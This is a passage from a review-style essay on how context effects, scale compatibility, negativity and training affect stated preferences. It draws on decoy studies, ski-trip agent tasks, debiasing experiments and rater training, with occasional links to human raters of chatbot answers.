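Yang and Lynn reached a similar conclusion in *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect* (2014). In 91 attempts to produce the effect, across 23 types of product, they got only 11 reliable results, fewer than the size of their studies should have yielded if the effect were robust. Pictures and meaningful verbal descriptions made the effect substantially smaller.

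Simonson (2014), in *Vices and virtues of misguided replications*, replied that these failures were not surprising, because a decoy cannot do much if people already have strong preferences or don't notice that one option dominates another. He maintained that the effect often appears in properly designed studies, especially when price is one of the attributes. This is a reasonable defence of the effect's existence, but it also implies that a decoy will often make no difference. Carlson and Bond (2006), in *Improving Preference Assessment*, had already weakened the effect by showing people a list of possible attribute levels beforehand.

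More recent evidence suggests that attraction effects can occur with pictures. *Preferential attraction effects with visual stimuli* (Brendl and colleagues, 2023) found robust attraction effects when people could see an attribute as a quantity, such as the volume of a bottle. When the attribute was a quality such as colour, the decoy made the similar option less popular. This fits the Kool-Aid result, since flavours such as cherry and grape are not quantities, but it fits the wheels result less well, because a shaded area is also a quantity.

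Decoys may have little effect on raters who read whole answers from a language model, because reading an answer is similar to tasting a drink. Asking for scores first could change that. Frederick and colleagues found a small attraction effect, from 34% to 41%, when people rated the picture quality of televisions before choosing one, but found none when people first estimated the chances on the wheels.

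### Does context affect prices as much as choices?

If an extra option can distort choices, one alternative is a matching task with money as the answer, which asks people how much they would pay for each option and infers their preferences from the amounts. *Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay Less...* (Lee, Mazar and Morewedge, 2026) reports 22 studies that tested whether this reduces the influence of context. They proposed that people who name a price think of what similar things cost elsewhere, so the other options on the page matter less to them. If so, pricing should help only when the options differ on something that market prices reflect.

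In one of the studies, about 1,600 people compared two apartments. Apartment A had a 5-minute commute and apartment B a 15-minute commute. Each apartment also had a second number, which was 20 for A and 10 for B. For some people this was the number of months since the last renovation, which affects rents, and for others it was the number of minutes to the nearest supermarket, which affects rents less. A third apartment, with a 35-minute commute and a second number of 8, served as the decoy for B. The table shows the share who preferred B to A.

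| First attribute | Task | Without decoy | With decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months since renovation | Choice | 19% | 43% |
| Months since renovation | Willingness to pay | 44% | 39% |
| Minutes to supermarket | Choice | 49% | 65% |
| Minutes to supermarket | Willingness to pay | 48% | 57% |

The decoy changed choices in both versions. When one attribute was the time since renovation, the decoy had no significant effect on the prices people offered. In the supermarket version, it seemed to raise the share who would pay more for B, but the increase was only marginally significant. An earlier study with apartment size in place of renovation showed the same pattern. In both studies, the evidence that the type of attribute made the difference was significant but not overwhelming (p = 0.028 and 0.038). The decoy was better than B on the first attribute, so it was not strictly dominated, and it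 made B the middle option. The results therefore mix the attraction and compromise effects.

Asking for prices also removed a difference between asking people which option they wanted and asking which they would give up. About 600 people considered two real lotteries. One offered a 50% chance of $0.50, and the other an 80% chance of $1.50 with a 20% chance of losing $0.10. When people chose which ticket to receive, 93% took the second lottery. When they had both tickets and chose which to give up, only 58% kept it. Among people who stated prices instead, about 90% valued the second lottery more highly, whether they were buying or selling. This suggests that asking raters which output is worse may reveal different preferences than asking which is better.

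Prices that resist context may be no closer to what people want. Lee and colleagues told British participants that rents in an American city averaged either $1.50 or $3.00 per square foot. The median offer for the smaller apartment was $712.50 in the first case and $1,425 in the second, so offers depended heavily on the average people were told. *Incentivized and non-incentivized liking ratings outperform willingness-to-pay in predicting choice* (Hascher, Desai and Krajbich, 2021) found that people's ratings of how much they liked each food predicted their later choices better than the prices they were willing to pay.

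Asking people to value options in dollars also doesn't protect their judgements from context when there is no market price to consult. Lee and colleagues gave 203 people a well-known problem about responding to a disease outbreak, which describes the same outcomes either as lives saved or as lives lost. The wording affected people's preferences about equally whether they chose a programme or stated what share of its budget a government should spend on each. Individual chatbot answers have no familiar market price either, so asking raters to value them in dollars would probably not make their judgements less sensitive to context.

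## Experiments in which the values were taught and kept in view

An agent task lets researchers measure a bias directly instead of inferring it from contradictory answers. In Huber and colleagues' task, people evaluated ski trips for a company that had already set the value of every feature.

They ran two studies of this kind with MBA students, 80 in the first and 60 in the second. Students in the first study received $10 for taking part, plus a bonus of about $5 that depended on how closely their answers matched the company's values.

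### How the students learned the company's values

The trips had five attributes instead of the three in the earlier example. For one group of students in the first study, price had an attribute weight of 36%, slope quality 28%, chance of excellent snow 16%, travel time 11% and night life 9%. Each attribute had three levels, and the step from worst to middle added as much value as the step from middle to best. The students saw each improvement as a bar whose length showed its value. The bars had no numbers, which made it hard to turn the task into arithmetic.

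Training began with seven choices between trips that differed on only two attributes. In the first, students chose between a $300 trip with slopes graded 70 and a $900 trip with slopes graded 90. The cheaper trip was correct because the bar for price was longer than the bar for slopes. Students who chose correctly received congratulations, and the others read an explanation.

Nine matching exercises followed. In one, students named the price at which a trip with a 90% chance of excellent snow would be as good as a $300 trip with a 50% chance. The full range of snow is worth 16 points and the full $600 range of price is worth 36, so the better snow justifies paying about $267 more. After each exercise, the computer showed the correct answer (here $570) and a comment. An error of up to 10% earned "Very good", and one above 20% earned "That's not very accurate."

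The students did not practise rating. They saw the best and worst possible trips and learned that these deserved a 9 and a 1.

Each student then made 18 choices, 18 ratings and 18 matches, with the three tasks in random order. The trips now differed on all five attributes, so students had to extend what they had learned from simpler comparisons. The bars stayed on the screen throughout. In the choice task, students picked the best of three trips, and in the rating task they scored one trip at a time from 1 to 9. In the matching task, they first saw two trips without prices and picked the better one. The computer then gave the other trip a price, and students filled in the price for their favourite that would make the two trips equally good.

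People might have ignored the bars and relied on their own feelings about money. To check this, Huber and colleagues divided the 80 students into four groups and changed the names of the two most important attributes. Slope quality replaced price as the top attribute in one group, and waiting time at the ski lift replaced it in two others. The values behind the names stayed the same, and the results did not differ significantly between the groups.

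### From answers back to part-worths

Huber and colleagues estimated from the answers what values the students had actually applied. For ratings, they used regression to find the part-worths whose sums best predicted the scores. For matches, they used the differences between the two trips on the other attributes in a similar regression to predict the amounts students filled in. For choices, they estimated the part-worths with the extension of the Bradley–Terry model to sets of more than two options.

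The students' answers were pooled for each task. In an ordinary survey, pooling can combine the answers of people who want different things into an average that describes none of them. This was less of a concern here because everyone in a group was working from the same values.

The three sets of part-worths were in different units. The researchers set the worst level of each attribute to zero and multiplied each set by the constant that brought it closest to the company's values. Attribute weight and low-end weight are both ratios of differences between part-worths, so neither step affects them.

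The table shows how far each task moved these two measures from their correct values. The changes are relative, so a 46% rise takes a weight of 36% to about 53%.

| Measure | Choice | Rating | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of the top attribute, first study | −7% | −9% | +46% |
| Weight of the top attribute, second study | −9% | −21% | +23% |
| Low-end weight, first study | +39% | +18% | +6% |
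| Low-end weight, second study | +30% | +21% | −5% |
| Seconds per answer, first study | 19 | 11 | 26 |
| Seconds per answer, second study | 48 | 20 | 53 |

In both studies, matching gave significantly too much weight to the top attribute, but the decreases in choice and rating were not statistically significant. For low-end weight, the increases in choice and rating were significant in both studies, and the changes in matching were not.

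### The attribute people fill in

A price weight of 53% leaves 47% for the other four attributes, which should have had 64%. Their value in dollars therefore falls by about half. In the snow exercise, a student with this bias would answer about $435 when the right answer is $567. In the second study, the loss was about 30%, so the corresponding answer would be about $490.

Scale compatibility predicts this bias, since students always filled in the top attribute. The bias appeared even though the training had addressed it directly, with students practising nine matches and seeing the correct answer after each one.

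However, participants always filled in the most important attribute, so the experiment cannot fully separate scale compatibility from a tendency to exaggerate whatever matters most. The second explanation seems unlikely, because in earlier experiments the most important attribute counted for less in matching than in choice. An agent task that varied which attribute was missing would settle the question.

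Students' matches followed the company's weights very closely, except on the attribute they filled in. Huber and colleagues infer that if an employer asks staff what a new health benefit is worth in dollars, the answers will probably be too low. But if staff price two benefits, the ratio between the prices should be about right, because the same distortion shrinks both.

The bias was half as large in the second study, which included three more matching exercises. The reduction can't be attributed to the extra practice, because the company's values were also more complicated in that study and students spent about twice as long on each match.

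### What negativity does to a comparison

In the choice task, negativity was large enough to change which trip looks better. For example, if two equally important attributes are each worth 0 points at their worst level, 50 at their middle level and 100 at their best, a trip with the middle level of both totals 100 points, as does a trip with the worst level of one and the best level of the other.

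A 39% rise takes the low-end weight from 50% to 69.5%, so the middle level of each attribute counts for 69.5 points. The middling trip scores 139, while the uneven one still scores 100. The middling trip would score 118 with the smaller bias in the rating task, and 106 with the bias in matching.

If value rises evenly between the worst level and the middle one, someone with the average bias in the choice task would see a middling trip worth 36 points on each attribute as worth 50 on each. They would therefore see no difference between that trip, worth 72 points in total, and one worth 100.

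The students' impressions were a poor guide to this problem. On a scale from 0 to 100, their confidence in their answers was 63 for choice (the task with the most negativity), 57 for rating, and 43 for matching (which had almost none). They also found choice the most realistic and the easiest of the three tasks, and all three about equally interesting.

### Values that rise unevenly

Matching may have done well in the first study by accident. All the steps between levels were equal, so a task that led people to treat every step as equal would have looked accurate. Huber and colleagues designed the second study to rule this out.

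They divided the 60 students into two groups. In the first group, slope quality and night life gained most of their value between the worst and middle levels, while snow and travel time gained most of theirs between the middle and best levels. The second group had the opposite pattern. The value of price rose evenly in both groups. Because these values were harder to apply, training now consisted of 11 choices and 12 matches.

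The correct low-end weight was 72% for attributes that gained most of their value early and 29% for those that gained it late. Matching reproduced both patterns well, with only a slight tendency to even out the steps. Ratings hardly distinguished the two patterns. Students seem to have known roughly how good each trip was but been unable to express such details on a nine-point scale.

Consistent with this, students spent nearly half a minute longer on each choice and each match than in the first study, but only nine seconds longer on each rating. Huber and colleagues suggest that more thought helps with choosing and matching because people can recognise a good choice or a good match. It helps less with rating, where the difficulty is deciding which number on an arbitrary scale fits a trip. Students still found choice the most realistic task and felt most confident in it, but they now found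 matching the most interesting.

The second study also tested Klein and Bither's cutoff theory, which predicts that a low weight of 29% will fall and a high weight of 72% will rise. Contrary to this prediction, choice and rating raised the low weights, while the high weights showed a weaker bias or none, and in some cases fell.

Huber and colleagues conclude that the results give the theory almost no support and fit negativity instead. But negativity alone doesn't explain why the bias nearly disappeared when the low end already had most of the weight. People may also have evened out the steps, which would raise weights of 29% and lower weights of 72%. Evening out alone doesn't explain the results either, because it would have left the average of the two patterns near 50%, where it started, and it predicts no change in the first study. Most likely, people both showed negativity and evened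 out the steps.

### Could noise or crude reading of the bars explain it?

Random error can look like a bias under some conditions, so Huber and colleagues simulated students who answered with different amounts of noise. The noise made the differences between part-worths smaller and less regular, but none of the simulations produced negativity or the pattern of attribute weights that the real students showed.

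A more elaborate kind of noise could have given the bad end of an attribute more influence on people's answers. This would happen if people judged differences at the bad end more precisely than differences at the good end. Huber and colleagues accept this possibility, but doubt it would be productive to try to distinguish it from people simply giving the bad end more weight. The result is the same for someone who wants to recover the company's values.

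They also considered whether students had looked only at which bars were longer, not at how much longer they were. If so, the estimated part-worths should have kept the right order, apart from random errors. But in choice and rating the order changed, and more than 80% of the changes favoured steps at the bad end.

Another limitation is that the three tasks differed in more than the form of the answer, since students compared three trips when choosing and two when matching but saw only one when rating. Some of the extra negativity in choice may come from the larger set, which encourages screening, and a choice between two trips might show less. Set size cannot explain all the negativity, because ratings showed a significant amount with only one trip on the screen.

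### The missing prominence effect

Huber and colleagues expected the choice task to exaggerate the weight of the most important attribute, because earlier research had reliably found this prominence effect. Instead, the weight was, if anything, slightly too low.

The students made a different mistake, which Huber and colleagues call an equal-weighting bias. In choices and ratings, the students treated the leading attributes as more similar in importance than they were. The researchers plotted the weights in the students' answers against the correct weights for the three most important attributes. Correct weighting would have produced a line with a slope of 1. The slope averaged 0.68 in the first study and 0.57 in the second, both significantly below 1.

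The correct weights of the first and third attributes, 36% and 16%, are 20 percentage points apart. A slope of 0.68 reduces the gap to about 14 points, and a slope of 0.57 to about 11. The last attribute on the list was an exception, losing about half of its 9% weight in the first study. Students seem to have taken several attributes seriously and saved effort by neglecting differences in their importance. Russo and Dosher had already found equal weighting in 1983 when people compared two options, and the ski-trip studies extended the finding to choices among three options and ratings of single options.

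Huber and colleagues offer three reasons why their students behaved differently from people in earlier experiments. The trips had five attributes, while most studies of prominence used two. The students applied values they had been given, while earlier participants had to work out their own. And the bars may have encouraged students to consider several attributes in turn before deciding.

The experiment can't show which of these reasons matters, because every student received training and saw the bars, and nobody chose a trip for themselves. Its results have to be compared with those of other experiments, such as the ones in *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*, where people evaluated options with two attributes by their own standards. Huber and colleagues leave open whether similar training and a display of values would help people choosing for themselves.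 To find out, researchers would need groups with only the training, only the display, both and neither.

The design is much stronger as evidence that biases exist. The extra weight students gave to bad slopes can't be explained as sincere dislike, because the company had specified exactly how much bad slopes mattered. Bias also remained when students had a financial reason to be accurate and the correct values in front of them. However, we can't estimate from these studies how much larger the biases would have been without that help.

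### Does it matter that people decide for someone else?

Acting for someone else is probably not what removed the prominence effect. *Differential weighting in choice versus advice* (Kray and Gonzalez, 1999) found in three studies that people who give advice favour the more important attribute more than people who choose for themselves. In the first, 138 people considered two jobs that differed on two attributes. Some chose a job for themselves, and others advised a best friend or an acquaintance. Those who advised an acquaintance were more likely to recommend the job that was better on the more important attribute.

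A second study, with 62 people, used two jobs described by three attributes. One job was fairly good on two of them, and the other was good on the one that people generally consider most important. People choosing for themselves picked the first job more often than advisers recommended it. The third study used a real university budget cut that would force some students to change their main subject. Among 170 students, those advising someone in another department were more likely to recommend staying than those deciding for themselves were to choose it.

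However, these advisers had to guess what mattered to the other person, while Huber's students were told. An adviser who is unsure of a friend's priorities may fall back on what people in general consider important, which an agent with explicit instructions doesn't need to do. The two findings are therefore compatible, and they make the stated values or the larger number of attributes a better explanation of the missing prominence effect than the agent's role.

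Agents could still show less negativity than people choosing for themselves if negativity comes partly from loss aversion and losses hurt less when they fall on someone else. Eight studies in *Self–other decision making and loss aversion* (2012) support the second assumption. People choosing for others were less loss averse in gambles, in choices without risk and in decisions about social matters such as being liked.

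*Deciding for Others Reduces Loss Aversion* (Andersson, Holm and colleagues, 2013) reports a similar result with real payments and participants drawn at random from the Danish population. On average, people took the same risks for others as for themselves when no losses were possible, but took more risk for others when they were. The researchers modelled the decisions and attributed the difference to lower loss aversion. According to a summary from Lund University, people whose decisions affected both themselves and others behaved like those who decided only for others.

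If these results apply to ski trips, people choosing their own holidays would show even more negativity than the students did. But more recent evidence makes the difference look small or unreliable. Mayiwar (2025), in *(Almost) No Evidence of Self–Other Differences in Risk Preferences and Cognitive Processing*, ran four preregistered experiments in Norway with 1,337 participants, including financial advisers at a trade union, leaders in local government and hospital staff, most of them leaders. They chose between a safe and a risky plan for situations such as a pension or a round of layoffs. Some decided for themselves and some for a client or a colleague.

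Each participant saw the problem twice, once with the outcomes described as gains and once as losses. In all four experiments, people preferred the risky plan more when the outcomes were described as losses. This effect was about as strong when they decided for someone else, and they didn't report relying less on intuition or feeling less emotional arousal than when they decided for themselves.

The scenarios were hypothetical, and a change in preference after a change of wording is not a direct measure of loss aversion. The experiments also could not have detected a very small difference. Mayiwar cites an earlier meta-analysis that put the average difference in risk-taking at a tenth of a standard deviation, while even the largest of the four experiments was designed to detect effects of about a quarter of a standard deviation. It is reasonable to expect that deciding for others gives little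 protection from loss aversion by itself. Huber's students decided for others and, if loss aversion was the cause, still gave losses too much weight.

### Later experiments with known answers

Economists also use agent tasks and a closely related method, in which the experimenter tells people how much money each feature of an option will earn them. In *Discrete Choice under Oaths*, Jacquemet, Luchini and colleagues (2019) used the related method with students at the University of Aberdeen. The students could buy tokens and later sell them back at a price that depended on size, colour and shape. Being large added £4.00 to a token's resale price, being red added £1.00 and being a triangle added £3.00. A large red triangle therefore sold for £8.00, and a student who had paid £2.00 for it made a profit of £6.00. A small blue square sold for £8.50, but if it cost £3.00 the profit was only £5.50.

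Students made nine choices, each between two tokens and buying nothing. They picked the most profitable option 56% of the time when the choices were hypothetical and 60% when they earned the profit. Random picks would be right 33% of the time. Students who had an on-screen calculator as well as real payments reached 65%, though about half of them never opened the calculator. Only one of the 195 students in these conditions got all nine choices right. Some of the data came from *Are choice experiments reliable?* (Luchini and Watson, 2014), which had already concluded that money and more salient choices did little to improve the answers.

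This looks much worse than the result for Huber's students, whose answers followed the company's values fairly well on average. Both results can be right, because errors in individual answers may cancel out when researchers estimate part-worths from a whole group. The procedures also differed. The Aberdeen students had to add up figures and heard the instructions read aloud, while Huber's students had to compare bars and had practised with feedback. No experiment here compared the two procedures directly, so it is unclear whether the practice explains the difference.

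An oath did help in Aberdeen. When students signed a voluntary promise to tell the truth, 78% of their choices were correct, and 41% of the students got all nine right. A promise to carry out the task conscientiously raised the share of correct choices only to 64%, and a promise to fulfil one's duties only to 62%. All three oaths made students work more slowly, so extra time alone does not explain the difference.

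Jacquemet and colleagues take this to mean that people who had not sworn to be truthful sometimes knowingly chose the wrong token. The choices in the oath groups were hypothetical, so a wrong one cost the students no money. But students who were paid the profit from their choices were wrong almost as often as those who were not, and it is hard to believe they lost money on purpose. Perhaps the word "truth" changed how students understood the question. The group that swore no oath also came from the 2014 experiment, so some of the gap may reflect different students. The comparison between the three oaths is more convincing because the procedure was otherwise identical, but the mechanism is still unclear.

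Shubatt and Yang's phone-plan experiment was a larger agent task that allows a closer look at mistakes. The plans had two to four attributes, such as the device cost, a monthly fee and a data charge. Each participant had a one in two chance of a bonus based on how much money they saved the consumer. Sharper trade-offs led to more wrong choices and less consistent ones.

Shubatt and Yang then compared explanations for how the share choosing each plan varied across 662 questions. Relative thinking, a theory of distorted weights, holds that a given difference counts for less when the options span a wide range on that attribute. It explained 34% of the variation. Their own model, which has noisier comparisons but no distorted weights, explained 36%. Together, the two explained 42%. So even people with known and precisely defined objectives probably both weight attributes wrongly and compare options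 unreliably.

People might still be less prone to bias if they had thoroughly learned their own preferences instead of being given someone else's. Liu and Trueblood tested this in *The Effect of Preference Learning on Context Effects in Multi-alternative, Multi-attribute Choice* with online workers who chose between small counting jobs. One job might have three screens with 16 shapes each, and another four screens with 12 each. In some parts of the experiment, workers had to do the job they chose, so they could find out whether they minded crowded screens more than extra ones.

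Even after this experience, adding a third job as a decoy changed the workers' choices between the other two. This would not be expected if people were swayed by other options only because they hadn't yet formed a preference. However, the decoys tended to reduce the popularity of the job they should have helped. Liu and Trueblood found the same reversal in a separate experiment with consumer goods and gambles that nobody had a chance to try, so experience did not cause it. Their simulations suggest that the workers had learned how much each attribute mattered to them but still compared the jobs with one another.

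## Brief training and reminders of one's own objectives

The students in the ski-trip studies judged by values that a company had set and that stayed on the screen. Researchers who want to know what real customers value have no such preset values to show them. They can still teach people about likely mistakes, train them to apply a shared standard, or remind them of what they care about before they answer.

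### Lessons about biases

Early attempts to train people out of their biases had little success. *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) tested whether a single training session could do better. A US intelligence research agency funded the work and chose six biases that affect intelligence analysis.

The first experiment covered confirmation bias (favouring evidence for what one already believes), the fundamental attribution error (attributing people's behaviour to their character when their situation explains it) and the bias blind spot (thinking oneself less biased than others). The second covered anchoring, social projection (assuming others think and feel as one does) and representativeness (judging how likely something is by how typical it looks).

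The researchers randomly assigned people in Pittsburgh to either watch a 30-minute video or play a computer game for about an hour. In the first game, the player searches for a missing neighbour and makes decisions that tend to bring out the biases. After each of three levels, experts explain the biases, and players learn how biased their own decisions were and practise on new problems. The videos explain the biases and how to counter them, but include no practice or feedback.

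Participants took a bias test before the training, immediately after it, and again 8 weeks later in the first experiment or 12 weeks later in the second. In the first experiment, 243 people completed the first session, and in the second, 238 did. About 80% of each group returned for the final test. The table shows how far their average bias scores fell.

| Training | Immediately | 8 or 12 weeks later |
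|---|---|---|
| First experiment, game | 46% | 35% |
| First experiment, video | 19% | 20% |
| Second experiment, game | 32% | 24% |
| Second experiment, video | 26% | 19% |

Everyone received training, so these figures include whatever people gained from having taken the test before, which may not be trivial. *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions* (Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet, 2021) describes a similar experiment in which some people watched a video unrelated to biases. They were also less biased eight weeks later, though they improved less than the people who played the games.

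The comparison between game and video doesn't have this problem, and it suggests that knowing about a bias is not what reduces it. Immediately after training in the first experiment, people who had watched the video scored 69 out of 100 on recognising the biases and telling them apart, against 59 for those who had played the game, but the players were less biased. The second experiment showed the same pattern.

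Anchoring matters most for preference elicitation, because it is the usual explanation for scale compatibility. Training reduced anchoring by 0.7 to 0.8 standard deviations at first and by about 0.65 after 12 weeks. The game did no better than the video. However, people's answers to the different anchoring questions were only loosely related, so it is unclear what the test measured. Korteling and colleagues call the anchoring results meaningless for this reason.

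### Does the training carry over to a later decision?

People may do well on a test of bias because they know it is one. In *Debiasing Training Transfers to Improve Decision Making in the Field*, Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) tested whether training had an effect when nothing reminded people of it. The French business school HEC Paris offered its students the missing-neighbour game as a way to improve their managerial decisions. The students also had to solve a case about a car-racing team in a regular course, with a different teacher and no mention of the game. Training sessions ran over 20 days, so some students had played the game before they saw the case and others had not.

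In the case, the team can either race and risk an expensive engine failure or withdraw at a guaranteed cost. Two graphs with different scales, read together, show that the engine is almost certain to fail at that day's low temperature, but the possible winnings make racing look attractive. The case is modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*.

Of the 108 untrained students, 72% made the wrong choice, which was to race, compared with 59% of the 182 trained students. The accepted manuscript of *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* reports that trained students were 29% less likely to choose wrongly, but these shares imply 19%, the figure in the published abstract.

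The trained students had played the game an average of 18 days earlier. Of the 57 who had played at least six weeks earlier, 63% chose to race, compared with 57% of those who had played within the previous 11 days. The difference was not significant.

Students chose their own training dates, so the two groups may have differed from the start. The trained students did slightly better on a short test of reflective thinking, though this could also be a result of the training. Adjusting for this test, grades and work experience did not remove the effect. Sellier and colleagues also looked at the 50 students who trained within a day before or after the case, since their reasons for choosing a date were probably similar. In this group, 50% of the trained students and 86% of the untrained students chose to race. That supports a real effect, but with so few students the true difference could be anywhere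 from 6 to 54 percentage points.

In their written explanations, trained students gave fewer arguments for racing (an average of 1.45, compared with 2.07 for untrained students) but not significantly more against it. The training may have taught them to stop collecting support for the option they first preferred, although some may have written their arguments only to justify a decision they had already made.

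### Which biases has training reduced?

Korteling and colleagues looked for studies that measured bias at least two weeks after training or tested whether the training affected real behaviour in a different setting. They found 12, and only the one by Sellier and colleagues tested real behaviour. They concluded that there was not enough evidence that such training substantially improves decisions in real life. They also suspect that students in the racing case had learned a specific trick, which was to look for evidence against a hypothesis. That trick may not help someone asked how much a ski trip is worth, because they have no obvious hypothesis to test.

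The 12 studies contained 17 experiments on 14 biases. Confirmation bias, the fundamental attribution error and the bias blind spot each appeared in ten experiments, and anchoring appeared in six. None of the training dealt with the prominence effect, scale compatibility, negativity or the attraction effect. One experiment included framing, the tendency to decide differently when the wording changes. Four weeks after that training, participants had improved only on a combined score for statistical errors, such as ignoring sample size.

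The effects look smaller when researchers compare trained people with untrained ones. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) covers 54 randomised trials with nearly 11,000 students. Across the 41 studies it combined, training reduced bias by 0.26 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average trained student was less biased than about 60% of untrained students. The true effect may be smaller still, because every trial had weaknesses in design or reporting that could have distorted its results, and some signs suggested that studies with disappointing results had gone unpublished.

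In *Was Elon Right About Cognitive Biases?*, an article about the review, members of the team report that games worked better than lectures and that confirmation bias hardly changed. The review also lists representativeness among the biases that seemed hard to overcome. Morewedge and colleagues had reported large reductions in both biases. Their game may be unusually good, or it may look better than it is because they had no untrained group for comparison.

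The article identifies practice with immediate feedback as the key to successful training. Such feedback is hard to give on preferences because the teacher doesn't know the right answer. A company could warn customers that people tend to exaggerate the importance of price when they answer in dollars, but it couldn't tell a particular customer that an answer of $588 was too low.

### Teaching raters a standard or a list of errors

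Feedback is easier to give when an organisation can decide what counts as a good rating, as companies can when they ask supervisors to score their staff. Personnel psychologists have developed frame-of-reference training for these companies. Trainees learn which aspects of the job to judge, and what poor, average and excellent work looks like on each. They then score examples, and the trainer explains how experts scored the same examples and why. The aim is for everyone to mean the same thing by a 5. The ski-trip training was similar, but used the company's values in place of the experts' scores.

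*Rater training for performance appraisal* (Woehr and Huffcutt, 1994) combined the results of earlier studies and found that frame-of-reference training made ratings more accurate, meaning closer to experts' scores, by 0.83 standard deviations on average. *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) combined many more studies and found an average improvement of 0.50 standard deviations.

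Rater-error training takes the opposite approach and teaches supervisors which faults to avoid, such as leniency (giving scores that are too high) and halo (letting a general impression influence every separate score). In *Effects of Rater Training*, Bernardin and Pence (1980) found that students who had learned about these errors gave lower scores and varied them more from one aspect of performance to another, so by the usual measures they showed less leniency and less halo. But their ratings were less accurate than those of students without this training.

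Suppose that a teacher deserves a 6 for clarity, a 6 for preparation and a 5 for fairness on a scale from 1 to 7. A lenient rater gives 7, 7 and 6, so each score is one point too high. A rater who has learned to distrust high and similar scores might give 6, 4 and 3. These scores show no leniency and little halo, but their errors total four points, compared with three for the lenient rater. They also wrongly suggest that the teacher prepares badly.

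High scores and similar scores can be signs of error, but some people really are good at everything. A rater who learns to avoid these patterns has a new rule for filling in the form, but no better idea of what the teacher deserves. Bernardin and Pence described this as replacing one habitual way of responding with another. Their experiment shows that a measured bias can shrink while the answers get worse, though it doesn't show that warnings always do harm.

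The same could happen with preferences. In the ski example, loss aversion raised the low-end weight for price from 80% to 89%, an error of 9 percentage points. After a warning that people exaggerate the bad end of the range, the customer might treat both steps in price as equal, which would lower the weight to 50%, an error of 30 points.

Frame-of-reference training avoids this problem because trainees see the right score for each example, so they learn the size and direction of their errors. It is suitable when a developer has decided what "helpful" should mean and wants every rater to apply that definition. Because it teaches raters what to prefer, it shouldn't be used to find out what they themselves prefer. Raters will agree with one another more after training, which a developer could mistake for evidence that people share the same values. Trainees will also learn any bias the experts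 have.

### Showing people the possibilities first

Carlson and Bond developed a method that doesn't require anyone to know the right answer. Before asking students to choose, they showed some of them a list of the levels each attribute could take. For backpacks, the list included canvas, nylon, polyester and rubber, but gave no information about the backpacks on offer. Carlson and Bond expected students to form an opinion of each level as they read. The students could then use these opinions when choosing, instead of forming new ones under the influence of irrelevant details.

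They tested this in four studies, each with a different group of students:

- **Backpacks (68 students):** The corners of the page showed either dollar bills, to suggest price, or clouds, to suggest comfort.
- **Beach holidays (204 students):** Students had reservations at two destinations and circled either the one to keep or the one to cancel. One destination was middling in every respect, while the other had very good and very bad features.
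- **Hotels (105 students in the analysis):** Some students chose between two hotels, and others also saw a decoy that was worse than one of them.
- **Hotels with students' own lists (169 students in the analysis):** This study also used a decoy, but students wrote down the characteristics that might affect their decision instead of reading a list.

The table gives the share of students who preferred the option named in the first column.

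| Preferred option | Conditions compared | Without a list | With a list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper backpack | Dollar bills / clouds | 47% / 11% | 7% / 29% |
| Middling destination | Keep / cancel | 64% / 44% | 64% / 60% |
| Hotel better than the decoy | Decoy / no decoy | 79% / 55% | 75% / 82% |
| Hotel better than the decoy, own list | Decoy / no decoy | 76% / 56% | 61% / 58% |

The irrelevant detail had a significant effect in all four studies without a list, but never had the expected effect with one. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because an effect can be significant in one group and not in another even if the two groups hardly differ. A direct comparison based on the number of students in each group shows a clear reduction only in the backpack study, where the difference between dollar bills and clouds reversed. Chance could explain the reduction in each of the other three,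 but all four studies point the same way, and together they make a real reduction likely.

The list may also have influenced the choices directly. When there were only two hotels, it raised one hotel's share from 55% to 82%. It may have helped students recognise what they wanted or drawn their attention to features that this hotel happened to have. With 82% already choosing the hotel, a decoy could not have raised its share much further.

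Some of the lists gave students useful information, such as the average price of a backpack ($50). A student who knows this can tell whether a price is high without comparing two backpacks. But this information can't be the whole explanation, because writing their own lists also seemed to protect students from the decoy, and those lists contained nothing new to them. In both hotel studies, the lists did not change how important students said each attribute was.

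Carlson and Bond looked for more direct evidence that people form opinions as they read. They asked 89 students to rate how good or bad features of a holiday destination were. The students took an average of 4.41 seconds for features they had seen before and 4.55 seconds for new ones. The difference was statistically significant, but familiar text is also quicker to read, so this doesn't show that the students had already made up their minds. Carlson and Bond add that the method may work less well for attributes that people have to calculate with rather than simply like or dislike.

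They don't claim that choices made after seeing a list are better, but they cite an older study that comes closer to testing this. Wright and Kriewall (1980) surveyed high-school students about colleges a year before they applied. Some students first received a list of college features, thought about their preferences and made a practice choice. Their survey answers predicted their actual applications better than the other students' answers did. This preparation was more elaborate than reading a list, but the result suggests that thinking about attributes in advance can bring stated preferences closer to later behaviour.

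### Objectives that people leave out

When people write their own list of objectives, they forget much of what they care about. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, asked business students to write down every objective relevant to choosing a business school, a decision they had all recently made. The students then saw a list of 28 possible objectives, ticked those that mattered to them and marked the ones that matched something they had written.

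The 62 students in the analysis ticked 13.6 objectives on average, but their own lists had covered only 6.0 of them. On average, students had left out 4 of their 10 most important objectives, and 71% had left out at least one of their top five.

These students ranked the objectives immediately after seeing which ones they had missed, and may have favoured those they had thought of themselves. In a second study, 63 executives in a weekend business programme ranked their most important objectives about a week later, when they were less likely to remember which had been their own. Of these executives, 35% had originally left out the objective they ranked first, compared with 10% in the first study.

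More time to think did not solve the problem. In a third study, students who were about to choose a summer internship had a week to think about their objectives. The researchers encouraged them to ask other people for ideas and sent them a reminder halfway through. On average, the 28 students who completed the study still left out 7.9 of the 14.8 objectives they later ticked. They rated the importance of the objectives they had left out at 6.8 on average on a scale from 1 to 9, compared with 7.4 for those they had come up with themselves.

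People may tick a reasonable objective just because it is on the list, which would exaggerate how much they had forgotten. To check that students were paying attention, Bond and colleagues added an objective that nobody had mentioned, mentoring other employees, and it received an average importance rating of only 2.9. This shows that students didn't rate everything highly, but they gave the ratings after they had finished ticking, so it doesn't show how readily they ticked. Some students also claimed matches that were hard to believe, such as between "an enjoyable environment" and making good networking contacts, which made their own lists look more complete than they were and understated how much they had forgotten.

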